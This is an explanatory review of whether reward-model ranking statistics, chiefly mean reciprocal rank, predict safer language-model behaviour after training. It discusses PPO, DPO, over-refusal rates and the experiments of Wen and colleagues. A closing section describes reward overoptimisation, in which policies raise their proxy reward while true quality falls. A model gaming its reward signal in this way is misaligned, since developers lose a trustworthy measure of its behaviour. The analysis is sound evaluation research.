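# Does the reciprocal rank of the preferred answer under a reward model predict safer behaviour after training?

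## Reward models, sampled answers and reciprocal rank

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which should be higher the more people would like the answer. A language model writes too many answers during training for people to grade them all, so developers collect a smaller set of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

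The policy also learns from the reward model's mistakes. If harmful answers get high scores, training can make the policy more harmful while its score rises. Because training is expensive, developers would like to know beforehand whether a reward model is good. They can check this cheaply by testing it on answers whose quality people have already judged.

One such test has the reward model rank several answers to the same prompt. The reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the answer that people prefer, so it is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.2 for fifth. The average over many prompts is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. Few studies have tested whether a high MRR predicts a safer policy at the end of training.

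### Training a reward model

The raw material is a set of preference pairs. For each prompt x, a person sees two answers and picks one. Call the preferred answer y and the other y′. Most developers then assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, which turns two scores into a probability that a person prefers y:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. Training lowers the average of −log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) over all pairs. This loss is 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2 points, 0.69 when they tie, and 2.13 when the preferred answer trails by 2. The pairs that the model still gets wrong therefore have the most influence on training.

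To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and replace its last layer, which outputs probabilities for the next word, with one that outputs a single number (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *HAF-RM*). They keep the other layers, so the reward model starts with what the language model had already learned about text.

The training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change it. A refusal that scores 1 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily worse than a refusal that scores 3 on another. Training fits the order of answers within a prompt, and a ranking test checks that order. However, the two match only loosely, because training compares two answers at a time, while the preferred answer ranks first among ten only if it outscores the other nine.

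### What developers do with the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The effect disappears without the reward model. If the candidates in the ranking test come from the same policy, the share of prompts on which the preferred answer ranks first is also the share on which best-of-N returns it.

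PPO (proximal policy optimisation) changes the policy's weights. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes answers that score better than expected more likely and the others less likely. The algorithm also limits how far a single update can move the policy's probabilities, and it applies a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. Training raises roughly the average score minus β times the drift. The drift is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

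GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has the same aim as PPO but compares each answer's score with a different baseline. PPO needs an additional network to estimate the expected score for a prompt. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the prompt from the policy, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Answers that score above the average become more likely. Every score in the group therefore affects the update, including the scores of answers that a best-of-N sampler would discard.

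DPO (direct preference optimisation) does without a separate reward model. It works on the preference pairs themselves and lowers the loss

−log σ(τ [log π(y)/π_ref(y) − log π(y′)/π_ref(y′)])

where π is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability under the policy as it stood before training, and τ is a constant, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.1. The formula is the reward model's loss with the log-ratio log π/π_ref in the place of the score. So a policy that has gone through DPO can double as a reward model: compute the log-ratio for each candidate and sort.

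Safety claims have accompanied these methods from early on. In January 2022, OpenAI announced its InstructGPT models in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, describing them as much better than GPT-3 at following users' intentions, and as more truthful and less toxic. It also made them the default language models on its API. These claims compare policies after training, and a ranking test of the reward model can at best predict the result of such a comparison.

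### What counts as safer

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a test of how prone a model is to do harm or to help someone else do it, which is separate from what the model is capable of. The evaluator judges whether each answer raises or lowers the chance of harm, and how severe that harm could be. Anthropic adds that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations, and that the claim is only as sound as those evaluations.

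Experiments on trained policies rely mainly on three rates. The harmful-answer rate is the share of test prompts on which the policy produces harmful content. The attack success rate is the same share measured on prompts that an adversary has written to get round the policy's refusals. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the policy refuses.

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record from a firm that tests AI models, reports the chance that safeguards break within one attempt. On requests for help with chemical weapons, its November 2026 figures are 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, a 5.7% chance per attempt would grow to about 44% over ten. Real attempts are not independent, but success rates from studies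 that allow different numbers of attempts still cannot be compared directly.

The definition of safer behaviour should include over-refusal because a policy that refuses everything has a harmful-answer rate of zero. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks researchers applying for grants to count both harm and over-refusal as failures. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, presents an index that combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless requests of the same type, using a mean that gives refusals more weight. The index draws on five evaluations, one of which consists of adversarial prompts. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement.

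A ranking test that uses only harmful prompts cannot detect whether a reward model ranks a refusal first on every prompt. Such a model would get a perfect MRR on the harmful prompts, but a policy trained against it could learn to refuse harmless requests, such as requests for recipes.

Developers now measure behaviour with more than fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists static evaluations of known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers look for failures. The three rates above are static evaluations when they come from a fixed prompt set. Static evaluations also measure different things. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted statistical models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the variance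 between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it deals with harm that depends on context. A study that reports only refusals of harmful requests has plausibly measured just one of these factors. MRR may therefore predict some kinds of safe behaviour and not others.

### Mean reciprocal rank

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) comes from information retrieval, the study of search. In 1999 the question-answering track of TREC, a series of evaluations that the US standards agency NIST organises, had each system return five ranked answers to each question. For each question, a system earned one divided by the rank of its first correct answer, or zero if all five were wrong. This scoring suits search because a reader starts at the top and stops at the first good result, so the lower that result is ranked, the longer it takes to find.

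Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring*, carry the measure over to reward models with the usual cut-off, MRR@k: the rank counts only if it falls within the top k, and otherwise the question contributes zero. When each prompt has N candidates and exactly one preferred answer, and the reward model ranks all of them, no cut-off is necessary:

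MRR = (1/rank₁ + 1/rank₂ + … + 1/rank_Q) / Q

for Q test prompts, where rank_i is the position of the preferred answer on prompt i.

Reciprocal rank suits search engines because users read down a list of results, but nobody reads down a reward model's ranking. Best-of-N sampling returns the top answer and discards the rest, so a score of 0.5 for ranking the preferred answer second has no obvious meaning. The score is the same whether the top answer is nearly as good as the preferred one or gives instructions for making a nerve agent.

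A fall from first place to second lowers the reciprocal rank by 0.5, from second to third by 0.17, and from fourth to fifth by 0.05. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) therefore mostly measures how often the preferred answer comes first, with some partial credit when it ranks just below first. Public benchmarks of reward models often drop the partial credit and report first-place accuracy.

A reward model that ranks at random places the preferred answer in each of the N positions equally often, so its expected reciprocal rank is H_N/N, where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. That gives 0.75 for two candidates, 0.52 for four, 0.46 for five and 0.29 for ten. A mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.5 is slightly worse than chance with four candidates and far better than chance with ten. Comparing published figures therefore requires knowing N. Rescaling MRR to (MRR − H_N/N)/(1 − H_N/N) helps because random ranking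 then has an expected score of 0 and perfect ranking scores 1 at any N.

Reciprocal rank needs a rule for tied scores. A reward model with a continuous score rarely gives two answers the same score, but a language model that grades answers from 1 to 10, or labels them safe or unsafe, does so constantly. Suppose all five candidates get the same score. If the tester ranks the preferred answer first, its reciprocal rank is 1, and a useless reward model looks perfect. Ranking it last gives 0.2, and ranking it third, in the middle, gives 0.33. Averaging the reciprocal ranks over all five positions gives 0.46, which is the chance level and the only sensible result for a model that scores every answer the same. Breaking ties at random gives the same result on average. When scores are coarse, the choice of rule can easily change the measured reciprocal rank more than the choice of reward model does.

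Pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, is more common than MRR. If the tester pairs the preferred answer with each of its N − 1 rivals, pairwise accuracy on one prompt is (N − rank)/(N − 1), so each place the preferred answer drops lowers accuracy by the same amount, 1/(N − 1). With two candidates, the two statistics give the same information, since MRR is (1 + accuracy)/2.

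With more than two candidates, pairwise accuracy determines the preferred answer's average rank but not its mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Because 1/rank is convex, MRR for a given average rank is lowest when the preferred answer always has the same rank and highest when it is always either first or last. A pairwise accuracy of a over N candidates is therefore compatible with any MRR from about 1/(N − a(N − 1)) to a + (1 − a)/N. For five candidates and an accuracy of 0.75, the range is 0.50 to 0.80. A high MRR at a given accuracy thus comes from inconsistency, where the model ranks the preferred answer first most of the time and at or near the bottom otherwise.

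Gold-rank MRR takes the answer that the reward model ranks first, finds its position in the true quality ranking, and averages the reciprocal of that position. Ordinary MRR does the reverse, using the position of the best answer in the reward model's ranking. The two agree when the reward model ranks the best answer first, but can otherwise differ a lot. If a reward model puts the best of ten answers last and the second-best first, its reciprocal rank is 0.1 and its gold-rank value is 0.5. Gold-rank MRR is closer to what best-of-N delivers, and it was used in the one experiment that directly compared reciprocal rank with the performance of optimised policies. It takes more work to collect because someone has to rank all the candidates, whereas ordinary MRR needs only the identity of the best one.

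### Four harmful prompts

A hypothetical example shows how poorly these statistics can measure safety. Four harmful prompts each have five candidate answers: an ideal refusal that declines and points to help, a clumsy but safe answer, such as a curt refusal that lectures the user, and three unsafe answers. Reward model A ranks the ideal refusal first on three prompts, but on the fourth it ranks the ideal refusal last and an unsafe answer first. Reward model B ranks the clumsy safe answer first and the ideal refusal second on all four prompts.

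| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the ideal refusal | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| First-place accuracy | 0.75 | 0 |
| MRR (chance: 0.46) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Gold-rank MRR | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Prompts on which best-of-5 is unsafe | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Models A and B both have a pairwise accuracy of 0.75. A has the highest MRR possible at that accuracy, and B has the lowest, which is far below A's and barely above chance. Yet best-of-5 returns an unsafe answer on a quarter of the prompts under A and never under B. Gold-rank MRR does no better at identifying B as the safer model, although it is calculated from the answer that best-of-5 returns. A's gold-rank MRR depends on which of the unsafe answers ranked first.

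The problem is that the test counted only the ideal refusal as correct, so ranking a clumsy refusal above it lowered B's score as much as ranking an unsafe answer above it would have. If the tester instead accepts both safe answers and uses the rank of whichever comes first, as the TREC organisers did with correct answers, the result reverses, with B scoring 1.00 and A at most 0.88. Counting only the pairs that set a safe answer against an unsafe one also favours B, which gets all 24 right, while A gets at most 20.

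This example doesn't show that B is the better reward model in general. A policy trained against B might become curt and preachy, and may well over-refuse. The example also isn't typical. If reward models that fail to rank the ideal refusal first also tend to rank unsafe answers first, MRR will track safety in practice, even though it doesn't have to in principle. Only an experiment with real reward models can establish whether that correlation exists.

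### Two early uses

Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk's January 2024 study is about programming questions, not safety, but it computes MRR for reward models and then trains a policy against them, which is rare. They used GPT Neo, a small language model with 125 million parameters, and Python questions from Stack Overflow. They removed all entries containing code, links or images, which left 6,946 for training and 1,000 for validation.

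They trained two reward models on users' votes on answers: a regression model that predicted a normalised vote score, and a contrastive model trained on pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry loss. Since many questions had only one answer, they had the language model write 6,872 more and treated these as bad answers, because most were uninformative or wrong. The reward models reached validation accuracies of 93% and 95%, but these figures measure different things, because the regression model's accuracy was how often it got the sign of the score right.

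For the ranking test, the researchers drew 100 questions at random, sampled ten answers to each, and marked every answer by hand as useful or not. They then sorted the ten answers by each reward model's score, and separately by standard measures of text overlap with the reference answer from Stack Overflow. They repeated this for answers from the original model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and the model after PPO.

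| MRR@10 when sorting by | Original model | After fine-tuning | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression reward model | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Contrastive reward model | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-1 (word overlap) | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| BertScore (similarity of meaning) | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with the reference answer, beat both reward models on answers from the original and fine-tuned models. The reward models were at a disadvantage because they lack access to the reference answer. On answers from the policy after PPO, the regression model beat every other measure.

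Whether 0.43 is a good score depends on how many of the ten answers to each question are useful. The chance level of 0.29 assumes exactly one, but several may be useful, and the score uses the rank of the first. If exactly two were useful on every question, random sorting would also score 0.43. If only one were, 0.43 would be a solid result. Questions with no useful answer contribute zero and lower every score. The scores therefore allow comparisons within a column, where all scores come from sorting the same answers, but hardly any between columns. Even within a column, 100 questions leave a sampling error of several hundredths.

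PPO against the regression model was stable, and the average regression reward rose from 0.126 to 0.187. PPO against the contrastive model did not converge, and the policy began to produce repeated words and incoherent sentences. Yet the two reward models had nearly the same MRR, 0.387 and 0.379, on answers from the fine-tuned model, which was the starting point for PPO. On the original model's answers, the contrastive model had the higher MRR.

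The two reward models performed almost equally on the ranking test, but only one yielded a usable policy. One possible reason is that the contrastive model's scores on the starting answers varied about twelve times as widely as the regression model's, with standard deviations of 1.01 and 0.086. Reciprocal rank doesn't capture this difference because it depends only on the order of the scores. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk did not test this explanation, and two reward models are a very small sample.

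The HAF-RM study, from July 2024, is more relevant to safety. Liu and colleagues proposed training reward models that keep the layer that predicts the next word alongside the layer that outputs the score, lowering the Bradley-Terry loss and a DPO loss together. They compared this method with an ordinary reward model on five preference datasets, two of which concern safety: the harmless part of Anthropic's HH data, and Beaver Safe.

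Their statistic was top-k recall. For each prompt, a language model wrote several answers, four in the case of the small model Phi-2 and eight in the case of Mistral-7B-Instruct. A GPT model served as judge and ranked the answers. Top-k recall is the share of prompts on which the reward model's favourite was among the judge's k best. It therefore looks in the gold-rank direction, from the reward model's pick to the reference order. The figures for Phi-2, in percent, stand here next to pairwise accuracy on each dataset's own test pairs:

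| Dataset and reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Top-1 recall | Top-2 recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Helpful, ordinary | 64.3 | 43.6 | 73.9 |
| Helpful, HAF | 76.4 | 45.4 | 74.3 |
| Beaver Safe, ordinary | 76.0 | 29.3 | 49.7 |
| Beaver Safe, HAF | 84.0 | 32.7 | 53.4 |
| Harmless, ordinary | 69.5 | 17.2 | 37.3 |
| Harmless, HAF | 70.4 | 24.5 | 45.2 |

On the harmless data, both reward models order about 70% of the test pairs correctly but pick the judge's favourite answer no more often than random choice would. The ordinary model does clearly worse than random. Given its top-1 and top-2 recall, its gold-rank MRR must lie between 0.43 and 0.48, below the chance level of 0.52. The ordinary model for helpfulness has the lowest pairwise accuracy in the table but a top-1 recall of 44%.

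Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because a reward model trained on safety datasets mainly learns to separate harmful answers from harmless ones, and the answers that Phi-2 and Mistral write are mostly benign. The judge's instructions probably contributed, since they were about which answers people would prefer overall and didn't mention harm. Under such a judge, a harmlessness reward model would score worse for favouring the more cautious of two benign answers, even though it was trained to do so. These models may therefore still be able to recognise harmful answers. The result does show that a ranking score depends on the candidates and the judge, and that good accuracy on ready-made pairs can vanish when the candidates come from the policy itself.

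The Mistral results show the same pattern, with harmless top-1 recall of 9.5% for the HAF model and 8.7% for the ordinary one, compared with 12.5% for random choice. They are less trustworthy, though, because the reported figures are inconsistent. For the HAF model on Mistral, the main text reports an average top-1 recall of 18.2% over the five datasets, but the highest figure for any single dataset in the appendix is 17.4%. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so the two sets of numbers must come from different runs or contain an error. The judge is also given as GPT-4-turbo in the main text but GPT-3.5-turbo in the appendix.

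### The missing experiment

Liu and colleagues also used PPO to train policies against HAF and ordinary reward models. They built one pair of reward models on the two safety datasets combined and another pair, the chat reward models, on the three remaining datasets. GPT-4 then compared the resulting policies' answers after equal numbers of training steps. With the chat reward models, the policy trained against HAF won more often as training went on. With the safety reward models, it had a clear advantage mainly in the middle of training. The researchers think this is because both policies had become largely harmless on the test prompts by the end, so GPT-4 had little basis for preferring either.

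This is close to the experiment that the question calls for, but differs from it in two ways. First, the recall figures are for reward models for single datasets, while the safety policies were trained against a reward model for both datasets. Second, the outcome is a win rate. If GPT-4 prefers one policy's answers 55% of the time, both policies may be harmless, or both may be dangerous with one better written. Measuring the rates of harmful answers, successful attacks and over-refusals would have distinguished these cases.

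A literature search found no study that computes reciprocal rank on safety prompts and then measures how often a policy trained against the same reward model behaves harmfully, though the search may have missed one. Such a study would need only ordinary methods. Researchers could compute the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) for each of a dozen or more reward models on harmful and harmless prompts, train the same policy against each model with the same settings, and check whether the order of the MRR scores matches the order of the harm and refusal rates. The training runs would take the most compute. The existing evidence comes from experiments that change part of this design, usually the statistic or the outcome.

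## A direct test of reciprocal rank against the performance of optimised models

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) came closest to a direct test in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They calculated gold-rank MRR and several rival statistics for ten reward models, optimised a language model against each one, and checked which statistic best predicted how good the resulting policies were. Some of the prompts were about safety, but a reward model graded the policies' answers, and nobody counted how many were harmful.

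### Ten reward models that take turns as the gold model

Measuring how much a policy has really improved requires grading millions of answers, which is too many for people. Wen and colleagues instead used a gold reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. Reward models that approximate it are called proxies.

The researchers trained ten reward models from the same starting point, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on about 105,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets, two of which include judgements of harmlessness. The ten models differ in the share of pairs whose labels were flipped, so that the worse answer counted as the preferred one. Each model was used once as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 combinations of gold and proxy from only ten reward models.

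The sets of flipped labels overlap as much as possible. If one model is trained on data with 10% of labels flipped and another on data with 15%, their training labels differ on 5% of the pairs and share the same wrong label on another 10%. A proxy therefore repeats many of its gold model's errors, and some of the gold models measure quality poorly.

The starting policy was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For best-of-N sampling, it generated 1,280 answers to each of 2,733 prompts from RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. All ten reward models scored every answer, producing about 35 million scores. The researchers ran PPO with no penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

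They wanted to predict policy regret, the true reward lost by optimising against the proxy instead of the gold model. In its exact form, regret compares a policy with the best one within the same KL divergence of the starting model, and nobody can compute that best policy. Wen and colleagues therefore estimated regret with the normalised drop ratio (NDR):

NDR = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

Here J is a policy's average score from the gold model, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised against the proxy, and π* is the policy optimised against the gold model with the same settings. If the starting policy averages 1, the proxy-optimised policy 2.5 and the gold-optimised policy 3, the ratio is 0.75, so optimising against the proxy achieved three quarters of the gain from optimising against the gold model.

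A higher ratio means less loss, despite the measure's name. A ratio of 1 means no regret, 0 means optimisation did not improve the policy, and a negative ratio means it made the policy worse. So where the paper reports a positive correlation between accuracy and regret, more accurate reward models led to better policies.

### Reciprocal rank against its rivals

Wen and colleagues first measured pairwise accuracy on the answer pairs that come with RewardBench. They compared it with NDR using Spearman correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.753 for best-of-N and 0.610 for PPO. More accurate reward models tended to give better policies, but models with similar accuracy sometimes gave very different ones.

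The researchers then prepared five answers per prompt, ranked them by the gold model's scores and by the proxy's, and computed a range of statistics from the two rankings. One was gold-rank MRR, which uses the true rank of the proxy's favourite answer. The Spearman correlations with NDR were:

| Statistic | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterjee's ξ | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Pairwise accuracy, five answers | 0.656 | 0.671 |
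| NDCG | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Gold-rank MRR | 0.650 | 0.675 |
| Pairwise accuracy, two answers | 0.635 | 0.642 |

NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), another measure from search, scores the whole ranking but gives more weight to the top. The Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations between the two sets of scores or ranks were also compared, and they also beat two-answer accuracy. Kendall's τ adds nothing to five-answer accuracy because, without ties, it equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one and so puts the reward models in the same order.

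Gold-rank MRR's figure was 0.006 lower than five-answer accuracy's under best-of-N and 0.004 higher under PPO. Both differences are smaller than the ±0.018 and ±0.022 by which gold-rank MRR's figures varied over 64 different draws of answers, so the two statistics are effectively tied. Gold-rank MRR's figures were 0.015 and 0.033 higher than two-answer accuracy's, but those differences are also smaller than the ±0.039 and ±0.047 by which two-answer accuracy's figures varied. The table shows averages over the 64 draws, which removes most of this variation, so five answers probably predict slightly better than two. However, a developer has only one test set, on which the order could easily be reversed.

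These spreads measure only the variation from redrawing the answers. The ten reward models and the policies stayed the same in every draw, so the spreads leave out the error from the choice of models, which is probably larger. Even if the 90 combinations were independent, which they aren't, a correlation of 0.65 would have a standard error of about 0.06. The error on the gap between two statistics should be smaller, since both use the same models, but the paper doesn't give it.

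Results in an appendix suggest how unstable the PPO figures are. Wen and colleagues report results there for several KL penalties, including the zero penalty used in the main experiment. At zero, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and NDR is 0.484 in the appendix, compared with 0.610 in the main experiment. They don't explain the difference, which is about thirty times the gap between gold-rank MRR and five-answer accuracy under PPO.

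Chatterjee's ξ came first, but it is risky to use alone because it can't distinguish a perfect ranking from a reversed one. To compute it, one goes through the answers in the gold model's order and adds up the sizes of the jumps in the proxy's ranks. A proxy that ranks all five answers exactly backwards therefore gets the same ξ as a perfect one. The statistic can still work in this experiment because probably none of the proxies came close to reversing the gold model's order.

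Expected calibration error, by contrast, which compares a reward model's confidence with its accuracy, had no significant correlation with NDR. If a model is well calibrated and the Bradley-Terry formula turns a lead in score into a 90% probability, the higher-scoring answer should be the better one in 90% of such pairs. The weak result makes sense because multiplying every score by ten would ruin a model's calibration without changing which answers best-of-N returns. However, *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) reports that the best-calibrated reward models from RewardBench 2, the benchmark's successor, also tend to be accurate.

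### A second statistic called MRR

The paper also uses "MRR" for a score of how well a statistic identifies the best policy. For each gold model, Wen and colleagues took the proxy with the highest accuracy and found where its policy ranked among the nine proxy-optimised policies. They then averaged the reciprocals of these ranks across the gold models. "Selection score" is a better name because the score measures the statistic, not the reward model. Picking proxies at random would give about 0.31 on average.

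Accuracy on RewardBench's own pairs had a selection score of 0.633 for best-of-N and 0.517 for PPO. Gold-rank MRR on five answers had selection scores of 0.646 and 0.565, respectively. The 0.633 reflects how often the most accurate proxy led to one of the best policies. It is not a reward model's MRR, so it does not show that reward models rank answers moderately well.

### The choice of test answers

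Accuracy on RewardBench's own pairs predicted the best-of-N results (0.753) better than anything in the table above, but predicted the PPO results (0.610) worse than anything in it. The choice of answers therefore made more difference than the choice of statistic.

Wen and colleagues took the test answers from four language models in turn. Answers from Llama-3, the policy being optimised, gave the best prediction of the four for PPO (0.648) and the worst for best-of-N (0.644). Answers from Vicuna-7B gave the worst for PPO (0.527) and the best for best-of-N (0.703). The researchers concluded that test answers need not come from the policy. This is a fair conclusion for best-of-N, but under PPO the gap between Llama-3 and Vicuna-7B is more than twice the spread of either score. The PPO gap also fits Liu and colleagues' finding that a reward model can do well on ready-made pairs and no better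 than chance on the policy's own answers.

How well accuracy predicted performance also depended on the quality of the answers being compared. Wen and colleagues sorted many answers to each prompt by gold score, divided the ranking into bins, and drew the preferred answer from one bin and the rejected answer from another. Accuracy at telling middling answers from poor ones best predicted the best-of-N results, while accuracy at telling good answers from middling ones best predicted the PPO results. The researchers think this is because PPO optimises more aggressively, so its answers end up near the top of the gold ranking, where the proxy then has to judge answers correctly.

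It is odd that middling answers should matter most for best-of-1280, which returns only the answer the proxy scores highest. The PPO result is easier to believe, and it supports using statistics that focus on the top of the ranking, as MRR does. It also means that if a policy already refuses most harmful requests, a test that compares perfect refusals with blatantly harmful answers may be a poor guide to how further training will change the policy.

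With a fixed number of answers to score, more answers per prompt generally worked better than more prompts, and this held when Wen and colleagues replaced Llama-3 with Qwen-2.5-7B as the policy. The benefit shrank as the test set grew. Because getting people to rank answers costs more than scoring them, the researchers also tested a fixed number of human comparisons. They simulated annotators who make more mistakes on close calls, choosing the better answer 73% of the time when the gold scores differ by 0.5 and 88% when they differ by 1. More answers per prompt still helped for best-of-N, but the pattern didn't hold for PPO. In their conference slides, Wen and colleagues recommend adding answers instead of prompts but don't mention this exception.

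### The effect of a KL penalty

Developers usually run PPO with a KL penalty, so the results with a penalty are closer to practice than the main experiment. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and NDR rose from 0.48 with no penalty to 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05, and was 0.63 with a penalty of 0.10. The selection score fell from 0.52 to 0.40 and then to 0.38, which is not far above the 0.31 of a random pick. With a moderate penalty, accuracy was better at separating good reward models from bad ones, but worse at identifying the best.

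Wen and colleagues suggest that a moderate penalty makes PPO more stable, and therefore more predictable, but also limits how much reward the best proxy can add. A penalty of 0.5 could make training collapse. The size of these effects is uncertain because the figure for zero penalty differs so much between the two parts of the paper.

### Safety prompts

RewardBench groups its prompts into categories, one of which is safety. Wen and colleagues measured accuracy and NDR separately in each and compared all the combinations. These are the Spearman correlations for NDR on safety prompts:

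| Accuracy measured on | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.515 | 0.359 |
| Hard chat | 0.705 | 0.521 |
| Code | 0.521 | 0.442 |
| Maths | 0.497 | 0.332 |
| Safety | 0.687 | 0.533 |

A reward model's accuracy on safety prompts predicts how well the policy scores on safety prompts, though less reliably after PPO than after best-of-N. But accuracy on hard chat prompts predicts those safety scores about as well. Accuracy on safety prompts also predicts PPO's results on ordinary chat (0.611) better than on safety (0.533), so it seems to measure little that is specific to safety.

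The design makes this likely, because flipping labels at random lowers a reward model's accuracy on every kind of prompt, so a model with poor accuracy on safety usually has poor accuracy on chat too. Developers worry about a reward model that is excellent at chat but inaccurate on, say, requests about poisons. None of the ten models was built that way, so the experiment can't show whether a safety ranking test would detect such a model.

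The outcome is also an indirect measure of safety, because it is the gold model's average score on safety prompts rather than a measure of harmful answers, attack success and needless refusals. A gold model that learned from flipped labels may sometimes prefer a harmful answer to a refusal, and a policy that picked up this preference from a proxy would count as having low regret. The category results cover only accuracy, but gold-rank MRR would probably give similar figures on safety prompts, since it and accuracy performed alike over all prompts.

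Wen and colleagues also tested the effect of using test prompts that differ from the prompts used downstream. They had GPT-4o reword some of the test prompts or replace them with new ones from the same category. The correlation held up fairly well for best-of-N but weakened steadily for PPO as the share of changed prompts grew. However, they told GPT-4o to turn any safety-related prompt into a new safe prompt. If GPT-4o took this to mean a harmless prompt, the test sets contained fewer harmful requests as more prompts were changed. Accuracy on safety prompts was the best predictor of PPO results in four of the five categories, so losing those prompts could explain part of the decline.

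### Overoptimisation and the noise model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes reward overoptimisation as a case where the reward model's score keeps rising during training while actual quality eventually gets worse. Overoptimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The simplest version of the law is called regressional. It assumes that the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise:

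r = r* + z

An answer can get a high proxy score because it is good or because its noise happens to be high, and the highest-scoring answer of many usually owes its place to both. Wen and colleagues assume that r* and z are normally distributed with mean zero and variances σ_r² and σ². An answer with proxy score c then has an expected true score of d × c, where

d = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²)

So d is the share of the proxy reward that is true reward. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, d is 0.5, and a policy that gains 4 points of proxy reward gains 2 points of true reward.

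Accuracy depends on d as well. Take two random answers to the same prompt. The difference between their true scores has variance 2σ_r², and the difference between their proxy scores has variance 2(σ_r² + σ²), because the noise in both answers adds to it. The covariance of the two differences is 2σ_r², so their correlation is √d. The proxy orders the pair correctly when both differences have the same sign. For two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ, the probability of that is 1 − arccos(ρ)/π. Therefore

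accuracy = 1 − arccos(√d)/π

The researchers left this relationship as an integral and solved it numerically, but the closed form gives the same curve.

The model also predicts NDR for best-of-N. The winning answer's proxy score is on average m standard deviations above the mean, where m depends only on N. The proxy's scores have a standard deviation of √(σ_r² + σ²), so the winner's expected true score is d × m × √(σ_r² + σ²), which equals m × σ_r × √d. Choosing by the gold model would give an expected true score of m × σ_r. The predicted NDR is the ratio of the two, which is √d for every N.

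| Pairwise accuracy | Share of reward that is real (d) | Predicted NDR for best-of-N (√d) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

If this model were right, pairwise accuracy, gold-rank MRR and first-place accuracy would each depend only on d and increase with it, so all three would put a set of reward models in the same order, apart from sampling error. Random label flips produce reward models that differ mainly in how noisy they are, which may be why the statistics in the main comparison were so close. Reciprocal rank and accuracy can order reward models differently only when the models make different kinds of mistakes, as the two hypothetical models do in the previous section's example of four harmful prompts.

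The noise model also implies that the expected true score keeps rising with more optimisation, though by less than the proxy's score suggests. The experiments contradict this. Wen and colleagues tracked the gold score under best-of-N for proxies with accuracies of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. The gold score hardly ever turned downwards when the gold model was the one trained without flipped labels, but it eventually fell under nearly every proxy when the gold model was the one trained with 15% flipped labels. Accuracy was about the same in both cases, so it can't have predicted which policies would get worse.

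The plot of accuracy against measured d also had outliers. Some of the mismatch may come from how the researchers measured d. They normalised the scores first, and if this gave the gold and proxy scores equal variance, they were measuring √d instead. At an accuracy of 0.75, d is 0.5 and √d is 0.71. The normalisation can't explain the falling gold scores, which the researchers attribute to other forms of Goodhart's law and to variables they did not identify.

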